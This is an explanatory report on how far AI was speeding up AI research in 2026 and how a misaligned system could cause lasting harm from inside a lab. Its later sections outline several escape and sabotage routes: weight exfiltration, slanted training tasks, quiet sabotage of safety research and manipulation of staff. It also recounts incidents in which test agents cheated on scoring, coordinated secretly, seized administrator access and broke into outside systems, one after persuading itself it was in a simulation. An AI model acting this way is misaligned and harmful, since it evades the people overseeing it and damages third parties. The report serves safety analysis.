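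Leading labs expect AI to find better algorithms. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said progress could accelerate as AI takes on more of this research, even if training runs don't grow much. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, partly due to AI, could come as early as 2027. Both know far more than outsiders about how well their labs' models do research, but these are still forecasts.

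### Training time and parallel work

Training a frontier model from scratch takes months. If every doubling of the software required a new three-month training run, the example with λ = 1.2 would reach that three-month minimum at the sixth doubling. From then on, progress would be fast but would no longer accelerate. Eth and Davidson think labs could get around this limit. More efficient algorithms shorten training runs, and a lab can also improve a model it already has, as the scores of the Sonnet models suggest.

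Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, has a broader objection to the usual equation. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he notes that the equation allows arbitrarily fast progress if there are enough researchers. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to make changes, test them, and use the results to decide what to try next.

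AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a lab run more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also need enough useful work for all of them. They would have to divide it up, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

Trammell calls the tools that make this possible "parallelization technology", and mentions Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example. In his model, what happens depends on how fast these tools improve:

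- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual result holds, and r above 1 leads to an explosion.
- If they improve faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If they improve only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

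With a fixed stock of chips, an explosion still requires an r of at least 1, but even an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one.

AI systems that do research may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects that switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in research progress. But copies share blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

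Trammell still expects automation to speed up innovation greatly, but says that hardly anyone has studied how far AI research can be done in parallel. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. This would show how much less each agent contributes when many work at once, separately from how much harder new ideas become to find. Past growth rates reflect both effects combined.

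### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The calculations so far assume that AI can do all of the research. If it can't, the work left to humans may limit how much the lab speeds up. Suppose writing and running code takes half of a lab's research time, and AI speeds up that work by a factor of 100. If the other half takes as long as before, the lab as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or slightly less than two. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

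Research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running, may be one of the last research skills that AI automates. It is especially valuable when chips are scarce. A lab with enough chips to run 100 large experiments a year, which learns something important from 10 of them, would double its progress with the same chips if it learned something important from 20. AI with better taste than people would therefore ease the shortage of computing power, but AI with poor taste could quickly waste chips on bad ideas. Trammell thinks AI systems could develop taste much faster than people do.

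Taste is hard to measure, though. Toner and colleagues sort research tasks into levels, from engineering, to running experiments, to proposing ideas, to setting a lab's direction. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. They warn that clear data on those tasks might arrive only shortly before AI can do everything, and suggest tracking how quickly AI advances through the lower levels instead.

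Participants in the CSET workshop often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would go. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research, the speed-up goes from 20% to tenfold and then far beyond, and each bottleneck gives way soon after it appears.
- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share of the research, but the results are too small to drive further improvement, and capabilities level off early.
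- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, and overall progress waits for the ones it can't do.
- **Expanding pie:** people keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and AI can't yet do, so research may go very fast while people remain central to it.

People who expect slow progress and people who expect fast progress can both explain away evidence that seems to contradict their view. In 2025, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. Rapid automation of coding is also ambiguous. It might be a step towards automating everything else, or coding might be unusually easy to automate because a computer can check the result. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to detect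 an explosion in advance or to rule one out. Predictions with dates and numbers would help, because failed ones are much harder to explain away.

A middle position is that the feedback loop exists but is weak. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) agreed that coding assistants were making AI research much easier and expected at least a year of rapid progress, but didn't think this would lead to a fast takeoff. In the equation's terms, research labour could grow a lot while r stays below 1.

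### Whether research skill carries over to other work

Even if AI does all of a lab's research, it may not be good at much else. Some workshop participants found it obvious that a system able to run AI research would succeed at most other tasks. Others thought a lab would have to collect expensive data for each new field.

Toner and colleagues say that how quickly a system could move from AI research to many other fields depends on two things. One is sample efficiency, or how little data the system needs to learn a new task. The other is how far the task requires trial and error in the real world, with each experiment depending on the last. A system that learns from little data and can practise in simulation could make the move quickly. If it needs a lot of data or slow experiments, large effects outside the lab will lag behind automation inside it, which could give governments time to respond.

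That delay would probably vary by field. A new drug needs trials in patients, and a new material needs work in a laboratory. Hacking needs neither, because a model can practise on copies of real software running on the AI lab's own computers. The successors this loop produces could therefore be dangerous at hacking before they are much use to a drug company.

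## How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled, probably mainly because of AI. It based the estimate on internal data that outsiders rarely see.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

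METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had talked to Anthropic about a job and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future by criticising the redactions.

The evidence Anthropic redacted includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it.

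METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### The estimate and its range

METR's main estimate compares Anthropic's recent pace on well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined, to its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported more loosely that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A company can double its benchmark progress without releasing twice as many models or making them twice as useful.

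The estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index. METR calculated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year and, with METR's ratio, that implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. At the recent pace, a year brings about as much progress as 23 months did before.

| METR's figure | What it measures | Months of old progress in one year |
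|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Main estimate from AECI | 23 |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 18 to 34 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Estimates under other choices of analysis | 13 to 35 |
| 1.4 | Estimate with all developers' models included | 17 |
| About 2 | Overall judgement, including redacted evidence | 24 |
| 1.3 or 3 | Values that would not surprise METR | 16 or 36 |

The confidence interval accounts for scatter in the scores but not for the choice of method. Other reasonable methods give results as low as 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration. The analyst's choice of date at which to split the data can matter a lot. In an earlier comparison of the same kind, moving that date changed Anthropic's ratio from 1.86 to 4.28, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

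METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could make its later progress look faster than it was and the 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so the 1.4, which comes from a comparison that includes those rivals, could understate its progress.

METR had other doubts too. The pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get nearly everything right, so the remaining differences depend on a few hard questions. Nobody knows how closely progress on well-specified tasks tracks progress on messier work. But METR thought the true acceleration could be higher than its estimate if Anthropic was closer to automating its research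 than the evidence suggested.

### What the unreleased models add

Mowshowitz rejects the explanation that there was a single jump at Mythos, but Anthropic's earlier scores once made it look plausible. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend by Anthropic's calculation, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about 1 point above it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of larger models. If so, Anthropic might have gained a few points once by building a larger model, then returned to its usual pace.

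A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose the old trend is 15 points a year. If a new model adds 6 points at once and the old trend then continues, the total gain after five months is 12.3 points. If there is no jump but the trend rises to 29 points a year, the gain is 12.1 points. After ten months, the gain is 18.5 points with the jump and 24.2 with the faster trend. Only results from later models can distinguish the two explanations, and several of the later models on METR's chart were internal.

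Those models kept moving further from the old trend. Mowshowitz notes that adding the most recent of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9 times. The increase was small, but the data no longer fitted a single jump followed by a return to the old pace.

METR's scores also fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a smaller acceleration. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the trend after the jump could be 1.63 times as steep as before. A new model takes time to affect its successors, because researchers have to learn to use it and the next training run has to finish. When dprkay allowed for this by starting the steeper trend ten weeks after the jump, it was 1.69 times as steep as the old one. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice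 the old pace only recently. The scores' error bars are too wide to settle this.

People also disagree about how much outsiders can learn from public models alone. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments the blogger nostalgebraist started in 2024, finds a break in Anthropic's trend in late 2025 using only public models and Epoch AI's ordinary index. On that reading, the unreleased models confirm an acceleration that outsiders could already see. Nostalgebraist also disagrees with METR about what caused the acceleration.

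### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Extra computing power for experiments could still explain part of the gain, as Tadepalli suggested.

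Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this number is to treat a doubling of the pace as the product of two factors, 2^0.8 (1.74) from AI and 2^0.2 (1.15) from everything else. They had not expected AI to contribute so much so soon. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model.

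Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders have to judge the 80% against rival explanations without seeing the evidence for it. nostalgebraist offers a good rival explanation, based on what happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they were still too weak. Anthropic's progress sped up in a similar way about a year later, so the same kind of training may explain its acceleration too.

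Epoch AI found that progress has sped up since 2023 on three of four public measures. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit the data best, with reasoning models showing a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. A late switch to reasoning models at Anthropic could also help explain METR's figure of 1.4, since an earlier trend that includes OpenAI's models already contains OpenAI's acceleration.

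METR's report quotes eleven Anthropic researchers, some of whom did not rank AI as the biggest factor. According to dprkay, one called hiring the biggest factor, another called it one of the two biggest, and a third favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

These explanations are compatible with METR's if each applies to a different time. Reasoning training could have started the acceleration in 2025, and AI assistance could have sustained it as the gains from that training shrank. A one-time improvement in training should make Anthropic's trend line steeper but still straight, while AI that does more and more of the research should make the line keep getting steeper. A year of scores is too little to tell which is happening.

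Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that some of the recent gain came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning. But he thinks sceptics about AI's role still have to change their minds about something, because if more research effort did not cause the acceleration, each unit of effort must be producing more progress than before. He also takes the doubling as evidence against the strictest views about shortages of computing power, though shortages could still appear later.

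### Anthropic's automation index

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also reported an index that sorts its research and development work into six levels, AL0 to AL5, by how much of the work Claude does on its own. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that 26%, and Anthropic rated none of the work as fully autonomous.

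Claude models did most of the rating. This makes it practical to classify far more work than people could read, but a model may overstate a similar model's contribution. A constant bias would affect the 26% more than the trend, since it would also inflate February's figure. A growing bias would be worse, because the ratings could rise faster than Claude's real share. This could happen if newer models describe their contributions more fully or more confidently.

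Even if it is accurate, the index only measures who is doing the work, so the speedup has to be measured separately. If the 26% of work that Claude led took no human time and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Time spent on supervision lowers that figure, and Claude's help with the rest of the work raises it.

Forecasters have nonetheless extended the trend. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Such dates are possible because Claude's share of the research rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, but Claude may have taken over the easiest quarter first.

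Anthropic's own experiments suggest that speeding up code is one of the easier parts of AI research for a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must make the code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not mean that frontier training would speed up by 52 times.

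In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and the ideal one in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

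Claude did worse at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models to suggest the next step. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic then repeated the test on 127 moments in which the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. The first result therefore shows that Claude can often improve on a researcher's mistakes, but not that it has better judgement overall.

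This matches what METR found at the company in the autumn. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but researchers saw "signs of life" that it might soon.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. By the third quarter, the figure was more than 45 times, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Anthropic said that even the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

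Part of the reason is Amdahl's law, since faster coding doesn't speed up the rest of a researcher's work. If coding takes five hours of a ten-hour project and becomes 8 times as fast, the project takes 0.625 + 5 = 5.625 hours, so the researcher works 10/5.625 = 1.78 times as fast. If coding became 45 times as fast, the researcher would work 1.96 times as fast.

People also have to review the extra code, and Anthropic says this review has become a bottleneck. The company now has Claude check every proposed change first. In a test on old code, Anthropic found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site.

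The ten-hour example assumes that each project needs the same code as before. In that case, researchers would produce only 1.78 times as much code per day. They produced 8 times as much, so they must have been writing code they would previously have skipped. The estimate of how much AI sped up research depends heavily on what this extra code is worth.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated how much faster researchers must be working overall if they produce 8 times as much code. He assumed that the extra code is worth writing and that researchers divide their time sensibly between coding and everything else. In the simplest version, where coding originally took half of a researcher's time, they would be working 2.83 times as fast overall (the square root of 8).

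The answer hardly changes with how easily code can take the place of other work. This depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution. When it is low, extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning to go with it. When it is high, researchers can get a lot done by coding more and doing less of the rest. Applying Kwa's formula to three values gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Overall speed-up |
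|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

In the first row, coding is so fast that researchers spend most of their day on other things. In the last row, coding has sped up less, but researchers spend nearly all their time on it. The overall gain is about the same in both rows, but only because the increase is to around 8 times as much code. With 45 times as much code, the same formula gives a gain of 3.7 for an elasticity of 0.5 and 12.2 for an elasticity of 2, so research speed is much harder to estimate from the third-quarter figure than from the second-quarter one.

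Kwa's more serious problem is that a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than a line in 2024, because AI tends to write more lines for the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers using AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Adjusting for the middle value, 1.83, reduces the 8-fold increase to 4.4 and the overall speed-up to 2.1. Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code and a speed-up of about 1.6.

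Some of the additional code is useful but didn't save anyone time. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. No one would have spent four years on it, so counting those years as time saved would greatly exaggerate the gain.

After considering these objections, Kwa still thought that coding agents probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate. Research itself speeds up less than this. Under Greenblatt's formula from the previous section, making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes research 1.77 times as fast if the chips stay the same.

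### What staff say about their own speed

Surveying researchers avoids counting lines of code but has its own problems. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast.

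METR has good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In its 2025 trial, it randomly decided which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. Some of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools, which is less likely at Anthropic in 2026. But the trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them at all. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, its wording and the respondents' poor calibration.

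By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times from internal models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reached a similar number by working backwards from METR's doubling, without using the survey. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Cotra's calculation starts from the fact that models improve through both better software and more training compute. If software supplied half of the earlier progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If software supplied two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for other uncertainties.

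If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to software progress, and computing power doesn't grow any faster, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up. Going 2 to 3 times as fast would therefore take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the pace. Cotra therefore suggests that the current gain for researchers may be about 10 times.

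The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks, because squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. If overall progress became only 1.4 times as fast, and software had supplied half of it before, software would need to improve 1.8 times as fast, which would take 3.2 times as much labour. The increase in labour could be smaller still if reasoning training caused much of the acceleration. But the calculation does show that doubling the pace of AI progress would take a much larger gain in researchers' work, so self-reports of 4 or even 12 times do not conflict with METR's figure of 2.

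### OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI reports a similar change in how its researchers work. In September 2026 it said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers running several coding agents at once, writing code faster and doing more experiments. The company expected overall progress to increase less than coding speed or the number of experiments, and people still chose its research priorities.

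According to the same report, OpenAI ran 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents for every working day by a person in its research organisation. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) explains that this figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. Eight hours spent on a failed idea count as much as eight hours spent finding a better training method.

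Spending on agents was also rising quickly. From a chart in OpenAI's report, dprkay estimates that the researcher at the 90th percentile was using $7,500 worth of AI a day by 15 August, about double the 10 July figure. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks OpenAI can afford only a few more doublings. Researchers could use AI more efficiently, but this might delay that limit by only a few months.

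OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, covering agent use and its cost relative to human labour, how researchers divide their time, the code and experiments they produce, and OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index. Along with the faster fall in pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain reported, this gives outsiders several ways to follow the company's progress, but OpenAI made these measurements itself. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside the company in 2026 testing how well it monitored its internal agents, but they did not measure research speed.

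METR, an outside evaluator, used internal records to estimate the acceleration at Anthropic. Its figure may not apply to Google DeepMind or other developers. A lab that adopted reasoning training earlier, has more chips for experiments or uses AI differently could have sped up by more or less.

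## How a misaligned system could cause lasting harm from inside the lab

A misaligned system could use its access to a lab's code, computers and next training run to do harm that people cannot undo, while hardly anyone outside the lab knew the system existed. Part of this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and spent several days on the attack before OpenAI realised.

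### The premises

To cause lasting harm this way, a system must be misaligned and capable enough to act on its aims, and people must either fail to detect it or fail to stop it. How capable it must be depends on what it tries to do. Getting a flaw past a busy code reviewer takes much less skill than keeping a stolen copy of a model running for a year.

A misaligned system can be scheming or reckless. A scheming system pursues a lasting aim from one task to the next. A reckless system breaks rules and harms outsiders to finish its current task, and has no reason to continue once that task ends.

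People can also detect a problem without stopping it. Staff may mistake a warning for a software fault, or understand it but carry on because a competitor is close behind.

In Apollo Research's 2025 report, Stix and colleagues describe two dangerous scenarios. The first is loss of control, in which a lab unknowingly uses a scheming system to automate its AI research, or even to replace its safety researchers. That work gives the system access and computing power, so it doesn't have to break in anywhere. In the second, rapid internal progress lets a company build up power unchecked, which disrupts democratic institutions either gradually or abruptly.

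### Harm through the lab's own research

A misaligned system could pass its aims to its successors if it helped train them. Models already write some of the tasks that labs use to train new models. A scheming system with that job would need to understand training well enough to predict the effect of a small change. It could then write tasks whose scoring slightly favours the wrong behaviour. The next model would start with similar aims, take over the same job and do it more skilfully.

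People could stop this by checking the training data, having older models they trust produce it, or going back to an earlier snapshot. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a mild case in which the company did the last of these. In February, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat during training, so it threw away three days of training and resumed from a snapshot saved before the behaviour appeared.

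A lab can revert to an earlier version of a model only if people notice the problem and still have a saved version without it. Recovery would become impossible once every model the lab could use to check or retrain the newest one shared the newest model's aims. The lab might have excellent test results at that point, and the system would not yet have harmed anyone.

A scheming system could also hide sabotage among the many honest mistakes. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Models could cheat on some, and others were broken. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, which left flawed tasks in training longer.

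A misaligned system could also do harm by doing safety research slightly badly. It would need the lab's trust and tasks that people find hard to check. It might choose a weak experiment, overlook a hole in a monitoring tool, or recommend a method that it expects to fail on stronger models. Honest researchers make the same mistakes, so sabotage would be hard to tell from ordinary error. A lab could defend itself by mixing in problems with known answers, or by having another developer's model repeat the work. The harm would become irreversible if people at the lab, reassured by the flawed research, decided to give a stronger system more control than they could later take back.

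The people who investigated the OpenAI incident had to rely on AI in this way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts of what the agents did and reasoned. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR did not catch the model in any outright lies, but was not confident that it would have noticed them.

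### Harm outside the lab

A system could move a copy of itself to a place where the lab cannot switch it off. It would need access to its own weights, a way to send them out, and chips to run them on, which it would have to rent or steal. It would then have to stay hidden, or move whenever someone found it. Labs can make each step harder. The weights are very large files, so limits on outgoing data make them harder to send out, and careful accounting of chip use would expose an unauthorized program.

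An escaped copy would lack the lab's computing power, so it would struggle to train a successor. People can shut down a single copy on a rented server. The escape would become irreversible only once there were copies in more places than anyone could find, or once the copies could reliably pay for new ones.

A system needs hacking skill, an internet connection and time to attack outside networks. It breaks into one organisation, collects passwords and keys, and uses them to get into more systems. A scheming system might do this to get money, chips or a hiding place. A reckless one might do it because the answer to its task could be stored on the target's network. A properly sealed test environment would prevent the attack, and a monitor that halts the agent in time would cut it short. Good defences at the target might also stop it.

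Most harm from hacking is reversible, because companies can change their keys and rebuild their systems. The harm would become irreversible if an attacker took over machines faster than defenders could recover them, or destroyed something that people cannot quickly replace, such as large parts of a power grid.

### Influence over people

The last route is for the system to influence the lab's staff. It needs regular contact with people in authority and a reason for them to trust it, and its ordinary work provides both. It could give excellent advice on almost everything and slant only its advice about its own permissions, monitoring and replacement. A lab could guard against this by leaving those decisions to people who do not consult the system about them. The situation would become irreversible once the people able to shut the system down were no longer willing to. There is less evidence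 for this route than for hacking, and such influence might leave no technical trace.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, combines several of these routes. A fictional company called OpenBrain has an unreleased system, Agent-4, that does AI research faster than its staff can follow. OpenBrain asks Agent-4 to help make its successor safe, but Agent-4 is misaligned and designs Agent-5 to serve its own aims. OpenBrain finds evidence of the misalignment, but in one of the two endings its leaders keep using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is close behind.

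Agent-5 then wins the trust of the company and the government. The economy booms, robots build factories, and most people are pleased. In 2030 the AI releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone. People had effectively lost control in late 2027. Weaker public models had already disrupted the job market by then, but that disruption did not show that the internal model was misaligned.

The scenario shows a coherent order of events in which control is lost first, prosperity follows and visible harm comes last. It is fiction, so it is not evidence that any of this is likely. In its other ending, the company responds to the same warning by going back to an older model and building safer systems, and people survive, which shows how much depends on the third premise.

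Human misuse of an internal system is a separate danger that could be just as hard to see from outside. A few executives or officials with sole access to a very capable system could use it to seize power, for example by hacking their opponents, planning a coup or running an organisation that would once have needed thousands of willing staff. Staff could refuse or talk to a journalist, but an obedient AI system would do neither, so better alignment with the operator's wishes makes this danger worse. The group could gain such an advantage that nobody could remove it, even before it acted publicly. The defences are rules that require several people to approve sensitive uses, records that insiders cannot erase, and outsiders who know what the system can do.

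### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to break in. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access.

METR found that about 1,200 AI agents had communicated on a message board that agents had improvised inside one of OpenAI's internal services. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual safeguards. OpenAI's technical report says that the company had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents,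 and that only a small number of staff used it.

The attack began with tasks that could not be done as intended. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30–40% of its target programs. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for a way to cheat, and within hours they had found how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they assumed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they tried to learn how the scoring worked. This led them to Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags on the first day, and the attack did not raise their scores.

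Agents did limited damage to Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on dozens of its servers, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after first getting in, they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

OpenAI's account also shows how many earlier signs its staff had seen:

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
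|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another notes during training and reached the internet | A team at OpenAI saw some of this late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over an internal service | After an alert, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, added protections and resumed testing |
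| 8–9 July | Built a new message board and regained internet access | OpenAI did not notice |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off and disclosed the break-in on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |

The events of 19 July were more serious for OpenAI, though they did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents gained full administrator control of a cluster of research computers and obtained credentials for several of the company's cloud services. They also made a network change that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain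 administrator access.

OpenAI then stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and by 25 July had halted all training and use of the main model involved. It reported no effect on customers' data or its products. The agents did not prevent the shutdown, so the incident was well short of a point of no return. But the third premise had held for weeks, because people had seen parts of the problem and let the work continue.

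### Anthropic's incidents and others

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left access open. The earliest case dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

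Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, and it did not stop on that account. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Early on, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026.
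- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself when it concluded that the target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That is rare, but a lab that runs tests on this scale should still expect a few such cases. The rate also doesn't account for one run affecting others. In the OpenAI incident, one agent's discovery quickly became available to hundreds of other agents.

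Incidents also occurred in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given models internet access. Anthropic said Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. OpenAI acknowledged two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, one involving an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. The institute had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, which may have contributed. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

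### Motive

The OpenAI agents' written reasoning suggests recklessness rather than a lasting aim. METR had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Agents could have more than one reason, and the system classified 97 as looking for information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check the classifications in detail, but the counts are so high that a fair number of errors would probably not change the overall result.

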